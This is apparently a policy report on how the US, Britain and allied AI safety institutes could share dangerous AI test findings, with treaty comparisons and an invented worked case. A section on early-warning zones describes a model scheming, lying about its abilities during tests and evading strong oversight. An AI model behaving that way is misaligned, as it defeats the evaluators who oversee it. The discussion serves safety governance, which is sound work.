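Even if AISI receives every model on time, it may learn less about what the Americans find. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the order to Anthropic. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires several agencies to build a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

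Developers can then voluntarily give the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order expressly does not create a compulsory licence or approval for new models. It does not mention allied governments. If AISI counts as one of the other partners, it gets access after the American agencies, as in the reported September request. A company that released a model to its partners and the public on the same day would leave AISI no time for a pre-release test.

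What the agencies learn from the classified tests could also be kept secret. Suppose the NSA gives a new model a secret set of hacking tasks and finds that the model can take over the control systems of power stations. The scores and logs would probably be classified too, because they would reveal what the tasks were. The order lets the agencies share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". If the NSA told the developer, the developer could not lawfully pass the finding to AISI, even though it concerned the developer's own product. CAISI could not send the result under the 2024 memorandum either, because an informal memorandum does not authorise the transfer of classified information. AISI would have to request the result through an intelligence channel, probably GCHQ, and the NSA could refuse.

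AISI would still own its own test results. It could test the same model on its own hacking tasks and publish the score. But it would not know whether the Americans had found something worse, and it might not know that the NSA had judged the model dangerous enough to restrict.

Some Americans also think the scheme is too closed. Senator Ted Budd, in the US Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026), accepted the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal for independent, government-funded research centres to run the tests, on the grounds that the NSA both helps to write the test and decides who has passed. Under the same proposal, NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Allies could then at least see whether they could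 qualify, though the results would remain secret.

Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September organisations on the left and right jointly asked the administration to release its unpublished framework for these reviews. It also describes British fears that only the US government would come to review advanced models.

### A wider dependence on the United States

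Allies were complaining about access to American AI before June. In March, *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs* (Sofi, 2026) argued that the United States had shut its AUKUS partners out of its best computers. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, combines the Energy Department's supercomputers into a platform for AI research. American companies can use it through standard research agreements, and the department signed up 24 organisations in December, all of them American. The order that created the programme offers foreign partners only to explore collaboration "to the extent appropriate".

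Sofi thinks this matters because AUKUS covers military AI and quantum technology as well as submarines. Training a model to interpret sonar data, for example, can take more computing power than Australia has. Australia and Britain can build their own machines, rent commercial ones or ask for American access case by case. Sofi considers all three options inadequate. He would extend the companies' research agreements to AUKUS governments, on terms that keep Australia in control of any model trained on its submarine data.

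Sofi shows that the allies have no established way to gain access to Genesis, not that they are banned from it. Genesis is a civilian programme, so its organisers may not have planned for AUKUS. His proposal also faces practical obstacles, because the United States and Australia do not automatically recognise each other's security clearances. Still, he had identified a weakness that the events of June made much more obvious. Governments in a close military alliance had no agreed right to use the AI systems on which parts of the alliance may come to depend.

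Louise Marie Hurel, of the defence think tank RUSI, was more concerned about how governments make these decisions. In RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, written while the June order was in force, she argues that Washington had turned access to AI into a national security matter that a few officials settle out of public view. Allies could lose a model overnight without knowing what standard they had failed to meet. She accepts that secrecy is sometimes justified, but wants governments and companies to agree on published levels of access, each specifying who may use a model, for what purpose and for how long.

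Hurel's levels would suit AISI, which needs deep access for a short time and one purpose. They would also make an interruption easier to recognise, since Britain could name the level of access it had lost. But a published standard would not bind a president who thought American security was at stake. Hurel recognises that standards bodies move slowly, and suggests starting with a shared vocabulary and basic rules on disclosure.

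Andrew Rogoyski and Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey proposed ways to reduce Britain's dependence on American models. Their white paper, summarised in the university's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), appeared on 27 August, five days before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, and has not been peer reviewed. They think Britain cannot afford to compete with the United States and China in building the most advanced models. Instead, they want it to run such models on British soil, out of reach of a "foreign kill switch", and to negotiate government-to-government guarantees of access rather than rely on commercial contracts.

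Running a model in Britain would prevent the US government from switching it off remotely, but would require exporting its weights. An administration that treated even remote use as an export would be unlikely to allow that for the newest models. A guarantee between governments is more realistic. It would address the weakness that the September request exposed, because Britain could object to the US government itself when a company withheld a model at that government's request.

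Open-weight models give Britain a fallback that it can run without anyone's permission, but many of the best are Chinese. Rogoyski and Woodward warn that the United States has reportedly considered restricting Chinese models at home. If it asked allies to do the same, Britain's main supply and its fallback would both depend on decisions in Washington. They also warn the United States that unexplained restrictions can harm everyone. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the Americans might one day have denied it GPS, and allies who lose access to AI without explanation may decide to build their own AI too.

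## Published proposals for sharing dangerous AI findings among governments

No published agreement between governments specifies which AI findings they must send each other, or how soon. Since 2024, researchers have published proposals ranging from a simple test for deciding what to share to a joint project in which allied governments would help build the most advanced models. The earlier proposals assume that the British and American institutes will both get early access to new models, which events in 2026 put in doubt.

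### Sorting information by the harm a leak would do

Thurnherr wrote her 2025 proposal for the British and American institutes, which have the most to share with the rest of the Network. For each piece of information that would be useful to share, she asks whether it could include proprietary or otherwise sensitive material, and whether a leak would advance AI capabilities or harm national security. Each answer can be yes, no or unclear.

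If both answers are no, the institute shares the information with the whole Network by default. If either answer is yes, the institute withholds it from the Network for now, but may still share it bilaterally with a trusted ally. Everything else falls into a "gray area", where each institute decides case by case.

| Tier | Answers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | No to both | Standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute |
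| "Gray area" | At least one unclear, neither yes | Detailed evaluation methods, preliminary research, capability forecasts, results on released models |
| "High trust" | Yes to at least one | Results on unreleased models, access to those models, model weights, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

Suppose AISI finds that an unreleased model can take over a hospital's computer systems. The result is commercially sensitive, so AISI would not tell the Network, but it could tell CAISI or another close ally. On the day of release, the result would move into the gray area, and AISI could consider telling Japan. By then, anyone able to use the model could be attacking Japanese hospitals. Under this rule, most of the Network would not get the warning before release, the only time it would give them advance notice.

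The two questions cause this problem because they cover only the harm a leak could do. Thurnherr lists the benefits of sharing each kind of information, but even a large benefit cannot outweigh a yes to the questions. A finding that could prevent a disaster gets the same treatment as one that would only interest other researchers. A third question, about what the recipient could do with the information before release, would fix much of this. An ally that could use the information to secure its hospitals within a week would then have a better claim to it than one that could not act on it.

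Her discussion of cyber incidents points to another remedy. A report that thieves had stolen a model would help other institutes prepare for its misuse, but a detailed report could show other thieves how to break in. She suggests that a less detailed version might be safe to share. The same finding can therefore belong to different tiers, depending on how much detail the institute includes.

She doesn't specify what kind of agreement should protect material an institute shares bilaterally. But she expects the framework to need frequent revision, partly because the two institutes could lose their better access to information, as AISI did with Mythos 5.1.

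### Warning allies before a capability is complete

In their 2024 proposal, Pistillo and Stix, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, seek earlier warnings of dangerous capabilities. They object that developers often disclose these only when they release a model. They would break each dangerous capability down into "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills that it requires. They compare this to a thief who cannot rob a vault without picking locks, and cannot pick locks without good hand-eye coordination.

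Developers and institutes would arrange these skills in zones leading up to a "red line", the level at which risk is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. The worked example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers. In the earliest zones, the model can reason about itself and about being overseen by people. Further along, it can lie about its abilities or goals during a test. Close to the red line, it can do this even under strong oversight. A developer would report the early signs when it first found them, without waiting for the model to deceive anyone.

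The developer would report to its national institute, which would alert the other institutes if they could keep the report secure. Pistillo and Stix prefer institutes for this job partly because most of them are not regulators, so a company can admit to a problem without giving evidence to the body that might punish it. The EU's AI Office is an exception because it both tests models and enforces the law, and Pistillo and Stix suggest a firewall between the staff who do each job.

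Protection would rise with each zone. An institute could treat an early sign as ordinary official information, mark later reports as controlled, and finally classify them. It might discuss the most serious findings only with the developer's security-cleared employees. A government could also set up a special access programme, which restricts information on one subject to cleared people who need it. Classification would also help companies, because American freedom of information law exempts classified information from release.

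To move reports between countries, Pistillo and Stix would use general security agreements that already exist, such as those the EU has with Britain and the United States. They point out that governments share sensitive information every day about banks, nuclear plants and disease outbreaks, so they see no reason why AI findings should need an entirely new system. They would also borrow two practices from American intelligence agencies:

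- The marking "REL TO" lists the countries or organisations that may receive a document. A new marking, "REL TO AISI", could give cleared staff at every participating institute access in principle, provided they needed the information for their work.
- A "tearline" separates the sensitive part of a report from a passage that is safe to share more widely. For a hacking test, the full report would contain the prompts and logs. The shareable passage might say only that a model due out within weeks had taken over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts.

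The tearline is the more useful of the two for a large group like the Network, because members that lack the clearances for the full report can still receive the shareable passage. It also makes the hospital case easier, because a warning can omit the developer's name and the method.

The zones are less certain to work. A model must acquire the skills necessary for a dangerous capability before it has that capability, but evaluators can be wrong about which skills are necessary. They might watch for a model that could find new software flaws and miss one that broke into networks by guessing passwords. A model can also pass through several zones between releases. AISI's expert-level hacking tasks went from unsolved to mostly solved in about a year.

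The existing agreements also work poorly for some zones. CAISI might mark a report from the middle zones as controlled but unclassified, in which case the EU's agreement with the United States would not protect it. The agreement would cover a report from near the red line, but few people could read it. In either case, the institutes would need a separate promise to warn each other.

Britain and Canada have come closest to this design. Their October 2026 partnership lets them share sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels, but the Cabinet Office announcement sets no thresholds, so officials will presumably have to decide case by case whether a finding is serious enough to send.

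### Getting the findings in the first place

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI's whole way of working, which depends on voluntary early access to models, has been under threat. If a developer, or the government behind it, refused access, an institute would have no findings to share, and neither Thurnherr's tiers nor the zones would help.

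*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) calls for an "AI threat fusion center" to help the government and AI companies within the United States share what they know. Hersman describes the clash over Mythos 5 in June as a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up the rules as they went along, without an agreed set of facts. The company knew what its model could do, but the intelligence agencies know more about which groups are trying to obtain such abilities, and that knowledge is highly classified.

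Combining evaluation findings with intelligence about threats would show which findings are urgent. A model's ability to design proteins matters more if an agency knows of a group trying to make a toxin. Hersman expects sensitive problems of this kind to emerge after the recent concern about hacking, and warns that tools built for cyber threats will not deal with them.

Such a centre could, however, make it harder to share findings with allies. Once officials had combined a test result with secret intelligence, the combined report would carry the classification of the intelligence. CAISI might then be unable to send AISI a result that had been unclassified when it left the developer. The centre could make the original test results easier to release by keeping them in a separate file.

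Other proposals concern the security of whoever receives a model. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* sets out ways for outside evaluators to test models securely, and warns against letting security concerns hinder safety-critical work. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that CAISI, the intelligence agencies and others agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility.

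A shared minimum standard could build on the five security levels that RAND, an American research institute, has defined for AI companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2025) reports that, as of September 2024, no company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. If the United States accepted one of these levels as sufficient for allied testers, AISI could meet it in advance and show that it had.

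This would help answer the American official's security argument for testing models first, but not his claim that the United States is entitled to go first.

### Building the models together

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies pool their money and chips and carry out the largest training runs together at highly secure sites. The allies could include Britain, the EU, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. As partners, the allies would have a stronger claim to know what the models could do than they have when a private company owns them.

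One proposal uses the F-35 fighter programme as a precedent. Allies joined the US-led programme at one of three tiers, which reflected how much they paid, how much technology they received and how soon they got the aircraft. An AI project could use similar tiers for its findings, with full test logs for the top tier and summaries for the lowest. But a country's financial contribution is a poor guide to how badly it needs a warning, because a small partner may run the same vulnerable software as a large one.

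Belfield compares his plan with leaving development to private companies and with a project run by one government. He ranks all three on seven properties:

| Property | Private companies | One government | US-led allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Secure | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Safe | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Unlikely to start a race | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Peaceful | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
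| Hard to misuse | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Feasible | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

The rankings are his own judgements, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate. The plan ranks first on five counts but last on feasibility, so he needs to explain convincingly why the United States would agree to it. He argues that allies could help pay for the computing site and its energy supply, which could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines, Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have plentiful electricity. If the United States shut these countries out, they could pool these resources in a rival project.

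He concedes that the rival project would be a poor second best, partly because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence. The threat to build it is therefore weak. The June 2026 order against Anthropic also makes his main plan look less likely, because a government that cut off its allies' access to finished models would have to change its attitude a great deal before it let them help build the next one.

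The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic about proceeding without the United States. It argues that a partnership of "AI bridge powers", broadly capable countries other than the United States and China, could develop its own advanced models and needs to do so to protect its members' sovereignty. Those countries could then share every finding about their own models without American consent.

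They would still lack findings about American models, which would probably be more capable and so provide earlier warning. Reuters reported in April 2026 that five US companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power. The partnership would have to catch up using only part of the remainder.

### Guidelines and ways to check them

The Institute for Progress asks much less of governments. Its 2026 report is about AI systems that take over the work of AI researchers, which could speed up AI progress and leave less time to deal with each new danger. It recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for managing this risk and the technical capacity for "verification".

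Verification means checking whether someone has kept a promise without having to trust them. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns that the chip was in use but not what it was computing, so a government could accept this kind of check even from a country with which it would never share secrets.

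In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of their report, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that slowing AI development would do more good than harm. They therefore chose measures that would have little downside, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research turned out not to be dangerous. Cooperation between institutes fits that aim. Guidelines would fall among Thurnherr's "no brainers", so the institutes could exchange them by ordinary email.

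The recommendation does not cover the findings themselves. The institutes might agree, for instance, that a company should call in outside evaluators once AI did more than half of its research. If an American company passed that point, the guidelines would not require CAISI to tell Britain. The company would probably also regard the figure as a trade secret, which would put it in the tier that Thurnherr would keep from the Network.

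### The case for a wider exchange

Every proposal that covers dangerous findings restricts them to some group. The opposing view is that wider and more open exchange would make more people safer, and Thurnherr gives several arguments for it. Institutes that see the same evidence are more likely to agree on standards. Companies then face fewer conflicting demands and gain less by moving to the country with the weakest rules. More institutes can also help with testing, which matters because even the British and American ones have limited staff.

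She also argues that countries without leading AI companies depend on the United States and Britain to detect dangers for them. If those two governments share little, these countries may reasonably wonder whether they can trust anyone to warn them.

Belfield would meet this concern by letting the Network grow into an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA. The institutes would first build secure ways to exchange data, such as the date a company plans to start training a model. Later they would agree on common safeguards, check that companies followed them and eventually inspect data centres. Countries that refused could lose access to advanced chips, which would give the plan more force than a voluntary exchange.

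He expects the process to take years or decades. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the agency now has 178 member states. But the Network has since moved away from his plan by narrowing its purpose to measurement, and the United States seems unlikely to push for a return to it. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*, published in June 2026, calls for shared public institutions across borders, but notes that the Trump administration's international AI work has focused on exports.

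Some researchers support cooperation even between rival governments. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the work that the United States and the Soviet Union did together on ways to verify limits on nuclear weapons. In their Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and the results helped arms control talks. The Institute for Progress also wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare for verification.

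The Soviet case supports sharing methods of measurement, since neither side had to reveal how its bombs worked. AI evaluators have a harder time separating how to measure a dangerous skill from how to create it, because the elicitation methods they use for measurement also help to produce the skill. Rivals could safely compare ways of scoring a test or checking a data centre, but not elicitation methods.

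The Hoover Institution also makes a positive case for closer allied groups, arguing that the United States should work with its allies to keep a democratic advantage in AI. It says governments must go beyond testing commercial products and find out what their most dangerous enemies could do with advanced models. An enemy who saw that work would learn which attacks the allies expected and which they had missed. Even so, the institution recommends overlapping circles of cooperation, so a country left out of the innermost group could still belong to a wider one.

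The case for openness is strongest for warnings and repairs, because an institute that learns of a flaw in widely used software protects few people if it tells only four allies. The case is weakest for jailbreaks and elicitation methods, which anyone who obtains them can use. Most people on either side could accept that division, and the main disagreement is over results from unreleased models. A tearline would remove most of the technical danger from such a result, but a leak could still harm the developer and make it less willing to cooperate.

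It is unknown whether the Network's ten members could keep a short warning secret for a few weeks, because their published joint exercises don't seem to have needed a secure channel. AISI could test this with little effort. With a developer's consent, it could send all of them a harmless result about an unreleased model and see whether the result stayed secret until the model's release.

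## Which terms carry over to AI findings: a comparison and a worked example

The 2024 memorandum on AI testing is as broad as the older agreements but has almost none of their rules. The table compares the 1958 agreement as it now stands, the 1956 redraft of UKUSA, the EU's security agreements with Britain and the United States, and the published summary of the memorandum.

| | 1958 agreement | UKUSA agreement | General security agreements | 2024 AI memorandum |
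|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to share | Yes, but only what the ally needs | Yes, everything, without waiting for a request | None | None, only an intention |
| Who decides | Both governments on most subjects; the supplier alone on weapon design and on risk | Both must agree to withhold a product; either can withhold a method after giving notice | The supplier | Each institute, within national laws and company contracts |
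| Onward release | With the supplier's permission, or if the supplier has already told the third state | Both must agree to nearly all dealings with third parties | With the supplier's written consent | No published rule |
| Security floor | The standards of August 1958 | Each side's rules follow jointly written principles | Matching markings, agreed standards, security visits | No published rule |
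| Reciprocity | Both must contribute to the common defence, though not equally | The two founders owe each other the same; other members receive less | Both protect what they receive | Both state the same intentions |
| Exit | One year's notice for information; the rest only by mutual agreement | At any time, on notice | Ninety days' notice (EU–US); ends with the trade agreement (EU–UK) | No published rule |

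### Which terms to copy

Governments rarely promise to share secrets. During the Brexit negotiations, the UK government's *Technical Note* (2018) proposed an agreement that would "facilitate, but not mandate" the exchange of classified information, and the UK and the EU later signed one along those lines. Such an agreement works when each side knows roughly what the other has and can ask for it. An AI institute can't ask about a model's ability if it has never heard of it, so UKUSA's duty to send material without a request is a better model for warnings and repairs. For elicitation methods, UKUSA's looser requirement to notify the other side is enough.

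The 1958 agreement requires joint decisions on most subjects, but making one for every AI finding would be too slow. The governments could instead decide once, in advance, which results trigger a warning. One trigger could be a model's first success on a test network where every earlier model had failed. The institute would then only have to decide how much of its method to include in the warning.

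The 1958 rule on onward release fits AI better than UKUSA's, because it would leave AISI free to test models with Japan. But it would still delay an urgent American warning if AISI had to ask Washington about each country in turn. The EU's agreement with Britain, in the text on IPEX, allows standing procedures that would avoid this delay. Short warnings could be a category of information that every member of the Network receives automatically, while test logs would still need consent.

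The minimum security standard would need the most change. Fixing it at the level of August 1958 was reasonable when warhead drawings were kept in safes. AI institutes keep their findings on computers, and the models they test are getting better at breaking into computers. A minimum fixed in 2026 could be inadequate a year later, so it would have to rise at regular intervals. Security visits, as in the EU's agreements, would let each side check that the other met the current minimum.

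A rule of equal exchange would exclude most members of the Network, which have few leading developers and, in some cases, very new institutes. The 1958 requirement to contribute to a common defence is easier to meet. A small institute could contribute by supplying tests in its own language, lending staff, or reporting attacks on its country's networks. But the requirement is vague, so a supplier that wanted to stop sharing could claim that its ally was not doing enough.

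A year's notice of termination would be longer than most AI findings stay useful, but it would do little to protect the recipient if the supplier could still stop sharing the same day. Requiring the supplier to announce any pause immediately would help more. Otherwise, AISI could receive no warnings for three months and not know whether American tests had found nothing or CAISI had stopped sending results. Both sides should also have to keep protecting what they have received after the agreement ends, as the EU's agreements and the amended 1958 agreement require.

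### Where AI differs from the older secrets

Critics of nuclear comparisons object that AI is a general-purpose technology with widespread civilian uses, is digital and hard to detect, is built by private companies, and changes fast. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She responds that the comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Her argument supports making the comparison, but whether each term carries over still depends on these differences.

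The most basic difference is that the American government owned its warhead designs but doesn't own the models that CAISI tests, so it can't promise them to an ally.

It can promise to share its own test results, though, if its contracts with developers allow this. CAISI has already renegotiated its older contracts once, and it describes its 2026 agreements as flexible enough to respond rapidly to advances in AI. Adding a clause that lets CAISI warn named allied institutes would be a modest change.

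A government can also promise not to block companies from cooperating with the other government. In Article III of the 1958 agreement, the United States agreed to authorise a company to sell Britain a submarine reactor. The same article, in the UK government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958), also allowed the company to pass on classified information about the reactor's "safety features". An AI version would authorise developers to give AISI access to their models and discuss dangerous findings with it, and would require the US government to notify Britain in writing before asking a company to stop. Developers would not have to cooperate, but such a provision would have given Britain grounds to object to the reported White House request of September 2026. Washington would probably insist, as it did for the 1958 sale, that the terms be acceptable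 to the US government, which would give it a way to avoid the commitment.

AI findings also go out of date much faster than warhead designs. The best evidence is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, which compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind. On the simulated network that AISI had used to test Mythos Preview, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. From these results, AISI estimates that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

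The estimate is rougher than it looks. On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier, and that model was not among the best at hacking, so the gap there was longer than seven months. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, which probably made them look slightly worse than they are. AISI does not predict whether open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April. Kimi K3, released later in July, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

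Even so, a gap of a few months is too short for the older procedures. A delay as long as Australia's wait for reactor secrets, nearly five months, would use up most or all of the lead that AISI measured. Governments should therefore agree on the terms before anyone has findings to share, and set deadlines in days.

A warning loses value as open models catch up, because by then anyone can see the danger. An elicitation method can become more dangerous over the same period, because if it works on a model that anyone can download, no developer can block it or withdraw the model. An agreement should therefore set short deadlines for sending warnings and protect methods for a long time. AISI measured the gap only for hacking, so its figure doesn't show how long a finding about biological weapons would stay ahead of open models.

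*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) suggests how to use the time. Sytsma's economic model for RAND assumes that the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls after someone first demonstrates it, so more and more people want it and can afford it. Export controls and limits on access delay this spread but don't stop it. He would use the delay to build defences, and above all to control the other things an attacker needs, which may stay scarce after the AI models no longer are. His economic model is theoretical and doesn't measure how long any delay lasts. But if he is right, an ally that receives a warning about an AI model's biological capabilities should tighten control of laboratory materials, because it can't keep those capabilities rare for long.

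An ally may also need the model itself to check a finding. British designers could study an American warhead drawing with their own knowledge and equipment. But if CAISI reports that a model took over a network in 6 of 10 attempts, AISI can't confirm that without running the model. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Sharing elicitation methods is likely to require the same for the same reason.

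Still, allies often don't need proof. A hospital can reasonably install a security update on an unconfirmed warning, because doing so takes little effort. A government would want to run its own tests before taking a payment system offline for a week. The evidence an ally needs depends on how disruptive its response would be, and governments could send many warnings before anyone had checked them.

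Companies and other defenders also need to receive warnings, because they run most of the networks that an AI model could attack. Under the nuclear exchange, only a small number of officials, scientists and military personnel held the secrets. Codebreakers had earlier faced the problem of getting secret information to the people who had to act on it. Their original security rules, in NSA (1946), stated that intercepts could not be fully effective in wartime unless commanders acted on them. The rules also imposed a duty of silence that lasted until an official notice lifted it, even if the secret had already appeared in the press.

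Defenders can act on an instruction that doesn't reveal its source, but an instruction to thousands of companies soon becomes public, and attackers can study it for clues to the flaw. Allied governments would therefore need to issue it at the same time, or the first country to act could expose the others to attack. The lasting duty of silence should not carry over, because it would invite more disputes like the one over Kusong. The exception for public information in the memorandum between Australia and Canada is a better model.

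### How far 2026 resembled 1946

In 1946 and again in 2026, the United States restricted British access to a technology the two countries had been working on together. Both times Britain had relied on the goodwill of the American executive. Congress did not know about Roosevelt's wartime promises, and the 2024 memorandum only stated intentions. American officials put their own country's security first, and Britain had no binding commitment to hold them to.

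The break in 2026 was much milder. The McMahon Act carried a maximum penalty of death, and Britain waited twelve years for access to weapon designs. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 lasted 18 days. About six weeks passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and the report that the US government had changed its position.

Britain also lost less in 2026 than it had in 1946. The 1946 act restricted information that British scientists had helped to produce, while AISI kept its own results, remained free to publish them, and could still test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and any open-weight model. Britain now wanted only to examine products that American companies intended to sell or supply to customers, whereas in 1946 it had wanted American knowledge to build plutonium plants and a bomb.

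Britain's bargaining position may be weaker now than after the war, when it had uranium ore to trade, because anyone can read much of AISI's work for free.

Britain's experience after 1946 is a poor argument for building its own advanced models, even though building its own bombs helped to reopen the exchange. The University of Surrey researchers think Britain can't afford to compete, and the exchange took twelve years to reopen, which is a very long time in AI. More importantly, the American official who defended the September request did not question British competence, so building models to prove it would not answer him. AISI's skill at testing is still worth having, because it lets Britain check what it receives and offer something in return.

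The stronger lesson is about timing. Roosevelt and Churchill could hardly have asked Congress to approve their agreements without revealing the bomb project. The AI partnership was public from the start, so the two governments could have sought binding terms then without exposing any finding. They could do the same now that access has reportedly resumed.

The historical evidence is less clear on whether cutting off allies keeps secrets safe. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord cites Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that key ideas about AI would leak even under security as tight as at Los Alamos, and that rivals would stay close behind. If so, excluding an ally would gain little time. But one of the spies, Klaus Fuchs, had come to Los Alamos with the British team, so an American official could use the same history to argue for fewer partners.

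### An invented case

Suppose Britain and the United States have agreed to send each other warnings by default and to give notice of any method they withhold. CAISI is testing an American model due for release in 30 days. In 6 of 10 attempts, the model finds an unknown flaw in a remote-access program used by thousands of offices, then takes over the test network behind it.

On day 1 CAISI marks the finding. It uses a tearline to separate a short warning from the elicitation method and from the test logs, which detail the flaw. It marks the warning as controlled but unclassified, a category that the 2024 amendment to the 1958 agreement protects. It marks the logs and the method SECRET, and AISI treats them as UK SECRET. The precedent for matching the two countries' markings is the table of EU and British markings, which also appears in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Exchange of Classified Information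 with the EU* (2021).

The developer's consent comes next. Its contract with CAISI allows warnings to named allied institutes and gives the developer one day to point out trade secrets in the text. The developer asks CAISI to remove the model's name, but CAISI moves it to the secret part instead, since British offices can protect themselves without it. The nearest precedent is the reactor sale of 1958. Without the contract's clause on warnings, the developer could stop this warning on day 2. The White House could still stop it, and no term in any of the older agreements would prevent that.

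CAISI sends the first notice on day 3. In a few lines, it explains what the model did, how sure CAISI is, when the model is due for release, and which feature of the remote-access program to switch off. It also discloses that it is withholding an elicitation method that greatly raised the score. UKUSA is the precedent for both parts of the notice. Its final 1946 text, quoted in Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*, required each side to share what it produced "as a matter of routine". Under Article IV of the 1958 agreement, the supplier does not vouch for accuracy, so CAISI can send the notice before it is certain.

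The notice also needs a secure route. The 1956 redraft, in NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), called for telecommunications links used only by the agencies, so that material could move quickly. AISI is part of the science department, so a message sent over the intelligence agencies' links might reach GCHQ in minutes and AISI the next day. On day 3 CAISI also reports the flaw to the program's developer, which starts fixing it. This follows the Canadian institute's advice to send jailbreak methods to the developer who can fix them.

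From day 4, AISI tries to replicate the result, using supervised access provided by the developer. CAISI holds back its logs for now so that the second test is independent. AISI builds a similar network, and the model takes it over in only 2 of 10 attempts. If the two tests were equally hard, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. But AISI knows CAISI has a better elicitation method, so it describes its own method and asks for CAISI's, much as Part B of the 1958 agreement requires British designers to show what they need. CAISI sends the method and the logs on day 12, and five of AISI's next ten attempts succeed.

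The institutes have some practice at this from their 2024 tests. More recently, UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the model's weights, so the institutes can work together quickly when no developer's secret is at stake.

Japan is the third ally. Japanese companies use the same program, and the two governments have agreed that confirmed warnings may go to every member of the Network. The Japanese institute receives this one on day 13. Waiting for confirmation has delayed it by ten days, which is a long time if the warning only tells people to switch off one feature. The governments might do better to immediately send advice that is easy to follow, and wait for confirmation only before recommending something more disruptive.

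AISI also wants to discuss the logs with Japan, but the logs are American, so it needs CAISI's permission under a rule like Article VII of the 1958 agreement. CAISI instead sends the logs directly to Japan on day 14 under the 2007 security agreement between the United States and Japan, assuming that agreement covers civilian test results. It then tells AISI that Japan has the logs, and British and Japanese testers can discuss them without asking again.

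The program's maker releases a fix worldwide on day 25. The model comes out on day 30, and both institutes publish the warning after reviewing the text together, as the 2024 amendment requires for anything based on shared nuclear information. The precedent for declassifying the rest is Article VIII of the 1958 agreement, which requires the two governments to maintain agreed classification policies. The two sides review the logs after four months, the short end of AISI's estimate. They keep the elicitation method secret for longer because it might work on open-weight models.

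| Part of the finding | AISI | Program's maker | Japan | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short warning | Day 3 | Day 3 | Day 13 | Day 30 |
| Details of the flaw | Day 12 | Day 3 | Day 14 | After the repair on day 25 |
| Test logs | Day 12 | No | Day 14 | Review four months after release |
| Elicitation method | Day 12 | No | No | Not while it could help attackers |

### How the risk of a leak grows

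Each new recipient adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking a particular finding. The chance that all *n* recipients keep it secret is then 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| The United States tells | Recipients | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1 | 2% |
| The rest of the Five Eyes | 4 | About 8% |
| The rest of the Network | 9 | About 17% |

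The 2% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. With nine recipients, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4% if each had a 0.5% chance of leaking, and about 37% if each had a 5% chance. Nobody has published leak rates for AI findings.

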